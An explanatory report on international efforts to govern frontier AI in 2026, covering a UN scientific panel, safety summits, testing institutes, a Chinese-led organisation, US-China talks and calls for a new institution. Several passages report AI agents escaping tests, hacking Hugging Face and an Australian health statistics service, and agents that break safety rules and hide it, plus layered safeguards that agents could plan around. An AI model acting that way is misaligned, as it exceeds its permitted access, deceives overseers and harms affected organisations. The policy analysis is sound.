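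The panel first gave a less alarming explanation, that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its network isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response had all failed at once, and a company can fix those. The panel's more serious concern was that present training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Better security would contain such agents for a while but would not change their goals.

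The panel recommended combining several layers of safeguards, as airlines and hospitals do. If four layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. That is good protection against occasional accidents, but 1,200 agents making a hundred attempts each would get through about twelve times. The protection is weaker if one agent finds a gap and tells the others. The panel worried about this kind of adversary, and asked whether safeguards designed today would work once agents could understand and plan around them.

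People did stop the agents, and the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. But it warns against treating the uncertainty as a sign that future systems will stay controllable. That seems fair, since one incident at one company cannot show how often such incidents will happen, only that they can happen outside an artificial experiment.

It also bears on the advisers' 2024 decision. The first development they thought might justify an agency was the prospect of AI that people could not control or contain. Two years later, the UN's own scientists reported that stopping one group of agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents even now. The panel's mandate does not let it recommend an agency, and it suggested only that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies run themselves. Guterres welcomed the brief the same day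 and noted a call led by Finland and Norway for governments to explore a new institution.

### Evidence without access

Some of the panel's members come from industry, but neither body has a right of access to the companies that make frontier models. According to the panel's July report, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and they decide what data to use, which safeguards to add and when to release a model. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel's access to evidence is even less direct, because its job is to synthesise existing research.

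The panel's distance from the laboratories delays its reports. The panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a laboratory discovery takes a year to reach the panel's yearly report, the systems may by then manage tasks three to eight times as long. The Hugging Face brief took only about two months, but OpenAI had disclosed that incident, and the panel could not have written about one that a company kept secret.

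A harsher criticism, which has some truth, is that the UN works only on how people use AI and ignores how companies build it. The resolution directs the dialogue towards sustainable development and the gap between rich and poor countries, and in February China asked the panel to treat help for countries with less technical capacity as a "core issue". But the dialogue's topics also include the development of safe systems and human oversight, and both of the panel's publications discuss training. The UN can discuss how companies build AI but has no power to monitor or stop that work.

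In their defence, the advisers argued that governments need a common scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy, and cited the IPCC's influence on climate negotiations. The nuclear precedent also gives their argument some support. When states negotiated over atomic energy, everyone knew what a bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is near or even dangerous.

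Shared evidence would also help the more ambitious proposals. Trade barriers against uncertified countries, or a worldwide ban on large training runs, would need the cooperation of many states that have neither frontier AI companies nor experts able to assess them. Those states have little reason to give up technology because an American company or campaign group tells them it is dangerous. They may be more willing to listen to a panel they helped appoint.

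But the climate precedent also shows that evidence alone can achieve little. States signed a climate convention in 1992, four years after the IPCC was founded, and global emissions kept rising. If governments insist on settling the science of superintelligence before they discuss inspection, they will face the evidence dilemma that the panel described. They could instead discuss inspection while the panel works, since nothing in the resolution prevents them from negotiating elsewhere.

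The panel would be more useful with better access. After the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and public AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they may decline. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027. It could ask for the panel to have a right to see companies' test results, but only national governments could compel the companies to hand them over. The United States, which has the most computing power of any country, voted against the panel's members.

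## Safety institutes, summits and the Chinese and American initiatives

While the UN was setting up its panel and dialogue, governments were making separate arrangements. The United States, which voted against the panel's members, has taken part in most of them. Some have given government experts access to models that companies had not yet released.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked as codebreakers. Countries including the United States, China and India agreed there to work together on the risks of frontier models (Business Standard, 2026). They created no organisation but decided to meet again.

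| Summit | Title | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on frontier risks; plans for a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety promises from sixteen companies; plan to link national safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without American or British signatures |
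| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Declaration with seven principles; voluntary sharing of tools |

The promises made in Seoul went furthest. Each company agreed to state in advance what risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. A year earlier, OpenAI's leaders had proposed a threshold that an international authority would apply.

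Eighty-six countries signed the declaration in New Delhi, about three times as many as at Bletchley Park. India delayed it for a day to collect more signatures, Free Malaysia Today reported. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, warning that regulation could slow innovation. This time it signed, although the head of its delegation had rejected global governance of AI the day before.

The seven principles concern skills, access, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, shared resources and economic growth. On security, the signatories wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognised industry-led voluntary measures. They also called for a Trusted AI Commons, an open collection of tools, tests and good practice for voluntary use.

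Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved. The United States had also signed at Bletchley Park, where the subject was catastrophic risk, so the signature alone is weak evidence of that. The wording is better evidence, because no government or company has to change anything to comply with it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, thought it important that there were any commitments at all, and wanted countries to build on them with binding ones.

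A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, noted that organisers had dropped the word "safety" from the title after the first summit. This was partly because the meetings grew. Few of the 86 countries have a frontier developer, and most of them want affordable AI more than they want limits on foreign companies. The host also had commercial interests, and the New Delhi summit attracted more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to Business Standard. Maas and Villalobos had warned that a forum open to everyone may agree only on the minimum that everyone accepts.

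The summits have therefore mostly brought people together, but they also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about thirty countries nominate experts to advise the writers. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the UN panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, they make no policy recommendations. They started about two years before the panel and cover a narrower subject. But the General Assembly appointed the panel, so governments outside the small group that began the summits have more reason to regard it as theirs.

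### The safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests models and works out how to test them better. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. A network of institutes and government offices held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

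In the network's first joint exercise, a trial of testing methods, experts from several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, sticking to a text it had been given, and performance in different languages. In a second exercise, members put dangerous or improper requests to two models in ten languages. They found that the models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the grading done by another AI.

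These are modest results, but an inspectorate would need them. If American and Chinese inspectors tested the same model and reached different conclusions, each government would suspect the other's inspectors of cheating, when they might just have phrased the questions differently.

The exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission, as they do for an unreleased model. The British and American institutes tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 under voluntary agreements and had no power to delay a release. A company can also decide how much time and access to give the testers. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, work under an agreement that binds the state. The EU is a partial exception within the network, because its AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market. The other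 institutes assess evidence and help to prepare standards, but they do not carry out inspections like the IAEA's.

The two leading institutes have also changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both still test for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The change in the American centre's instructions matters more for an international body, because they include guarding against what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Under those instructions, the centre can share testing methods with other countries but could hardly help them create an inspectorate.

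### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China was left out of the institutes' network. It proposed its own organisation in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month and warned that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

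On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Guterres attended the ceremony. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia. Arab48 (2026) counted twelve Asian and ten African countries among the founders, and also named Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The United States is not a founder.

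WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders also committed to wide consultation and shared benefit. Safety is one of several aims, and most of the others concern access and development. Neither Xinhua nor EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) mentions superintelligence, a limit on training, or any power to inspect or punish developers.

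*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. Treaties that create organisations usually take effect only after enough signatories have ratified them, and the July announcements gave no date for this. The IAEA's Statute came into force nine months after states signed it in October 1956. At the same pace, WAICO would legally exist from April 2027.

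As described so far, WAICO would convene states and perhaps help them share technology. It resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed, except that WAICO's founders have not announced any commitments that members must make in return for the benefits. Sharing advanced AI without such commitments could spread dangerous capabilities.

The offer is still attractive to the many countries that other AI initiatives have left out, since a poor country has little reason to wait for those initiatives to invite it. WAICO's members could also adopt safety rules later, as the IAEA's members added most of their inspection system after founding the agency. But China, which proposed and hosts the organisation, is the only member with leading frontier developers. Members that rely on Chinese technology would find it hard to restrain the companies that supply it.

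China also says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this in September 2026, days after China agreed to a separate arrangement with the United States.

### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi met at the White House and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

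The American government calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The American name therefore does not mean that the governments are discussing machines far more intelligent than people.

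Parts of the American agenda bear on superintelligence. Bessent said that the two sides might discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep terrorists and other private groups from using AI to obtain cyber and biological weapons. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. China's public summary listed only the risks and benefits of AI.

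Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. In mid-November, the American and Chinese governments had still not explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what either should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

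The criteria matter because, once a channel exists, silence becomes suspicious. Suppose that AI agents running on American computers break into a Chinese power company, and that China at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one to disguise 40 per cent of attacks. If China receives a warning, its estimate of the probability of an attack should fall from 50 per cent to 33. If it receives none, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent. But an American official might stay silent because the break-in seemed too small to report, and a Chinese official who expected reports of small incidents would draw the wrong conclusion.

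### The Shenzhen meeting

The governments had promised to hold the next exchange by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first phrase would require a person to take part in every such decision, while the second would leave out any action that a government considers minor.

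Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general principle of human control but no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would be broader, if China shares Bessent's view of it.

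TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. Monitoring would be difficult because an outsider who sees a missile land cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. The understanding covers only how armies use AI, so either country could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

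The officials' dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue's next round, but it is not clear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the two powers must agree first

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which is the main reason for wanting their governments to agree first. A treaty among all the other countries would leave the race unchanged. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 190, and once these two agree, they have the means to bring others in. MIRI's plan for a ban also begins with an agreement between the two.

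The Cold War offers some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests two months later. By 1968 they had worked out the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and persuaded many other states to sign it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation on AI could similarly start small, by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

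However, the hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened Washington and Moscow. In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments were still mostly concerned with winning. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips they rent in other countries, and China objected. Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep that lead. While the two governments take these positions, they can warn each other about accidents, but they can hardly agree to slow down.

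The columnist in Mint concluded that other countries should stop waiting. Each superpower can cite the other's progress as an excuse for not slowing down, so countries such as India, Brazil and Canada would have to break the deadlock. They could make access to their markets, schools, hospitals and power grids conditional on measurable safety commitments, without having to build better AI than the Americans or the Chinese. These commitments would include independent testing before anyone uses a system in areas such as policing, and public reports of failures. Bengio argued for a similar coalition at an event during the New Delhi summit.

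Companies could ignore one such country but probably not a group. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in each of ten countries, and the tests and delays those countries want would cost it $5 billion a year. If only one country insists, the developer loses less by leaving. If three insist, leaving would lose it $6 billion, so it does better to comply. The other seven can then ask for the same tests at almost no extra cost to the developer. The coalition therefore needs only a few members at the start, provided they all ask for the same thing.

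There are signs of interest. At the Security Council in September, France called for an international framework to regulate AI, and Britain said it would make the subject central to its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked for common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents. If he meant it, at least one leading company might accept part of what the coalition wanted.

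Market access gives middle powers much less leverage over superintelligence itself. The ten countries in the example are together worth $20 billion a year to the developer, which would not abandon a machine it expected to earn trillions. Rules about what a company may sell also do not cover what it does before it has a product. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model did this during internal training and evaluation, so a test before sale would have come too late. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on three months later would not have helped either, because Australia is not a party to it. To guard against such incidents, middle powers would have to make market access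 depend on what developers do inside their laboratories.

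## The Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution, 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution for the most advanced AI. Stubb published the call on behalf of twenty-two political leaders. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed it two days before he disclosed the intrusion into the health statistics service on 23 September 2026, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly.

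### Warnings from inside the companies

The signatories called for immediate action because AI systems had recently got round the safeguards on tests and broken into real systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had also hacked other organisations during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent.

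Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview on 16 September, and by then he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad. Norway could step in if an arms company were Norwegian, but most leading AI companies are American, so Støre needed other governments' help. Norwegian researchers disagreed about how serious the risks were and how fast AI was developing, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

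Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right".

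A company can take only the first step alone. Letting in an outside evaluator means giving up some secrecy, but a company that slows down could lose its lead unless its rivals slow down too. Companies that agreed on a common pace might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so they would probably need a government's permission. They would also have trouble getting everyone to join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted rapid development to continue, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

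### What the leaders asked for

Stubb, Støre and the other signatories made one request of companies, one of governments and one of the members of the United Nations, but did not call for a slowdown.

They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments would have to turn this request into law, because a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. Testing before release would also miss dangers that arise during the tests themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so testers would need secure facilities as well as access to the models.

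The leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. Their aim was to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This may have made the call easier to sign for governments that have no frontier companies to restrain.

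They asked UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the IAEA, as Altman and his colleagues had done with their own proposal in 2023. But the wording could describe bodies with very different powers.

| Function | A weak version | A strong version |
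|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Publish recommended tests | Write rules that members must put into law |
| Enable verification | Train national inspectors and help them compare results | Send international inspectors into laboratories and data centres |
| Convene states | Call a meeting after a government reports a dangerous ability | Call a meeting on its own evidence, while developers have to wait |

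Governments could create the weak version by giving a secretariat to the existing network of safety institutes. The strong version would be close to OpenAI's original plan. The word "enable" does not require the body to do the verification itself, because it could enable verification by telling others how to do it.

The third function is the most unusual because the forum would meet when AI reached a particular level of ability, whereas most international forums meet on fixed dates. Its members would have to decide what that level is, how to measure it and who could declare that a system had reached it. The UN's advisers left the last question open in 2024, when they listed developments that might justify an agency.

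The threshold has to be below the point of danger, because states need time to negotiate. Suppose governments fear a system that can complete a software task that would take a skilled person 160 hours, and they need a year to agree on a response. If the length of such tasks doubles every four months, the fastest rate the UN's scientific panel cited, it grows eightfold in a year, so governments should meet when systems can complete 20-hour tasks. At the slowest rate, a doubling every seven months, they can wait until systems can complete tasks of about 49 hours. A low threshold gives more warning, but governments meeting about systems that have not yet harmed anyone may decide to do nothing.

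The call is not binding and creates no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that governments would still have to negotiate the technical thresholds and any compulsory testing. They would also have to decide who pays, how members vote, whether inspectors may look at military systems, and what happens to developers that refuse to cooperate. Earlier proposals differ most on these questions, and the leaders could sign together partly because they had not tried to answer them.

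### Who signed

The twenty-two original signatories, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, came from twenty countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the total as twenty-one countries and the Commission. By late November the total was thirty-two states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

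The thirty-two countries behind the call make up about a sixth of the UN's members. Slightly fewer, twenty-nine, founded China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan was in both groups. The founders of the Chinese organisation signed an agreement to create it, while the countries behind this call have only asked others to explore creating one.

None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was an original signatory. Besides the United States and China, the call lacked Britain, which has one of the most experienced testing institutes, and France, home of Mistral AI, one of Europe's main developers. France's absence is a little surprising because it was about to hold a Security Council meeting on the same subject.

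The signatories still have some leverage. Four of them, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, are among the nine countries that MacAskill proposed as founders of a joint laboratory. The Dutch government has the most leverage, because the chipmaking machine manufacturer ASML is Dutch. But the leaders' call for an institution does not commit them to withholding these machines from countries that reject it, and the Dutch would lose exports under such a policy.

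### The Security Council, 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September and invited Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, to speak. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests.

Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and international agreements to promote technical methods of making AI safe by design. Without a common definition, a government that did not count an escaped agent as an incident could truthfully report none.

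Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, a rapid system for classifying and reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats. This was less than the inspectorate he had proposed in 2023. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. The UN's scientific panel had found no reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under human direction, so anyone who accepts both statements should want companies to stop building such systems for now. Altman could reply that a company might have strong evidence about one system, but someone would have to judge that evidence.

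Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed badly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add most if it also required governments to make companies guard against misuse. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and check that others kept their commitments. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported his promise that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each technology it released safe, though Anthropic would presumably decide how much was necessary.

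Delangue was more worried about secrecy and unequal access to AI. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, and wanted wider use of open-source tools. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that his company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Common standards could create the same problem, because a rule that stops a model from helping attackers may also stop it from helping the people they attack. But open publication is also risky, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after others have downloaded it.

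Governments disagreed more than the four speakers did. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal weight on development and security. He was open to international work on AI but did not commit China to an institution like the one proposed in the call. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would let any participant, including Russia, block a decision.

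The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

### The American objection

President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He called the technology amazing but said that his country would be careful. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He said that governments should build their own expertise and that international bodies should help by sharing good practice instead of creating a global system of regulation. He accepted that the frontier was moving fast but did not think this was a reason to stop development or restrict it through new global structures. He added that the United States had already taken steps to develop AI safely.

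This is a good argument, because engineers and a few national institutes know far more about frontier models than diplomats do, and a body that regulates without their knowledge may choose the wrong rules. For example, a treaty with the limit on training in the 2023 MAGIC proposal might have stopped dozens of models by mid-2025, and nobody can show that most of them were dangerous. National regulators can also try different approaches and copy the ones that work, while a mistake in a global rule affects everyone.

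Kratsios's argument is weaker when the harm comes from abroad. Even if Australia had hired the world's best testers, it would have had no right to enter OpenAI's laboratory before an agent reached Australian health statistics. Sharing good practice also does not change the race. Governments often acquire expertise by creating an institution that needs it, as they did with the IAEA.

His objection applies mainly to a body that regulates, and much less to one that convenes governments when a model becomes dangerous or helps national institutes check each other's results. The United States was already talking to China about AI incidents, so it did not reject all international arrangements. The US government might accept a weak version of the institution's functions while rejecting the institution.

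At home, the Trump administration preferred promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Such an auditor might do much of what the Finnish and Norwegian leaders wanted from independent evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so the government could not use it to punish a company that ignored the auditor.

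### Existing law as an alternative

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the call. He welcomed the leaders' wish to prevent harm but thought they had misunderstood the problem, because governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. The EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable for damage. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thought the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

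Spielkamp is right about the delay, and his remedy needs no new institution. It would also give companies a reason to improve the security of their tests immediately. However, the break-ins of 2026 might be hard to prosecute. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and a company whose agent escaped from a badly designed test can say it did not intend a break-in. Fines for negligence would fit such a case better than prison.

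Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the company behind it is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. It will spend far too little on prevention even if the courts always hold it liable, and no court could do so after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

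Enforcement would also depend on the governments that already have authority over the companies. A court in Nairobi could order an American developer to pay for damage in Kenya, but might need an American court to collect the money. Europe need not wait for a treaty before it enforces its own laws. The negotiations would hinder that enforcement only if politicians used them as an excuse for doing nothing else.

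### The Paris Call for AI Security

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about fifty participants, some by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury Secretary and executives of seven companies, including Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) described its commitments.

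Companies and governments agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the existing network of testing institutes. The tests would cover loss of control and whether models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Signatories would publish all but the sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection. They would also improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

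Developers promised to publish the known abilities, limits and risks of their systems, to help qualified outsiders evaluate those systems, and to have a way to interrupt them. Governments planned secure channels for whistleblowers, who might be the first to reveal an incident that a company had kept secret. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, which would meet part of Spielkamp's demand.

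These promises are more specific than the September call, and companies signed them alongside governments. The public collection of results could be especially useful to countries without their own testers. But the most important results, such as how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, are the ones a company has most reason to withhold as sensitive. Unless outsiders can check decisions to withhold results, the collection may consist mostly of reassuring ones.

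The French presidency gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also suggested making agreement to the principles a condition of market access.

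A condition on market access would give the Paris Call the penalty it lacks. Macron's condition would resemble the trade barriers that Trager and colleagues proposed, but it would apply to companies rather than countries. France shares a single market with the rest of the EU, so the EU as a whole would probably have to adopt it. The condition would also have to cover conduct, or a company could keep its access by signing the principles and then ignoring them.

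### Bridgetown, 23 November

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety two months after the Security Council meeting. Gill attributed the summit to the hacking incidents and growing alarm among governments. He told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He expected ministers from Finland and Norway to attend. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were also due to attend.

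Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at the summit. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. Gill said the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. Countries would build their own safety systems, similar enough for one government to understand and use another's results.

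Suppose Kenya wants to use an American model in its hospitals. Under such a framework, an American institute could test the model for dangerous abilities and publish the results in terms Kenyan officials understood. The officials could then test it in Swahili without repeating the American tests. If the model later failed in another country, they would hear about it. Gill also wanted governments to prepare for the risks that remain, perhaps through insurance or stronger national defences. Many have little capacity to do so. He cited figures showing that rich countries have about 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

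This would help with AI already in use, but it would do little to stop a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments could both adopt the framework and keep racing, since each would apply it in its own way. Military uses were not on the agenda in Bridgetown either. The framework is closer to what Kratsios had recommended than to the institution in the September call, though Guterres added that it needed "independent and credible oversight". Governments would have to decide who provides this oversight, and might cite that phrase to revive the proposal for an institution.

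The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted more than compatible standards. She thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and that buyers such as Barbados should be able to switch off the systems they bought. An off switch would protect a government from its own supplier, but to stop an agent attacking the bank from a computer in another country, Barbados would need help from that country's government.

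Guterres asked states to develop the framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close of the summit, he asked only that they begin discussions. The hosts' final declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, Berliner Zeitung reported in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. It contains no firm pledges of money, although Guterres hopes to raise about $3 billion initially for a fund to help countries build AI capabilities. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

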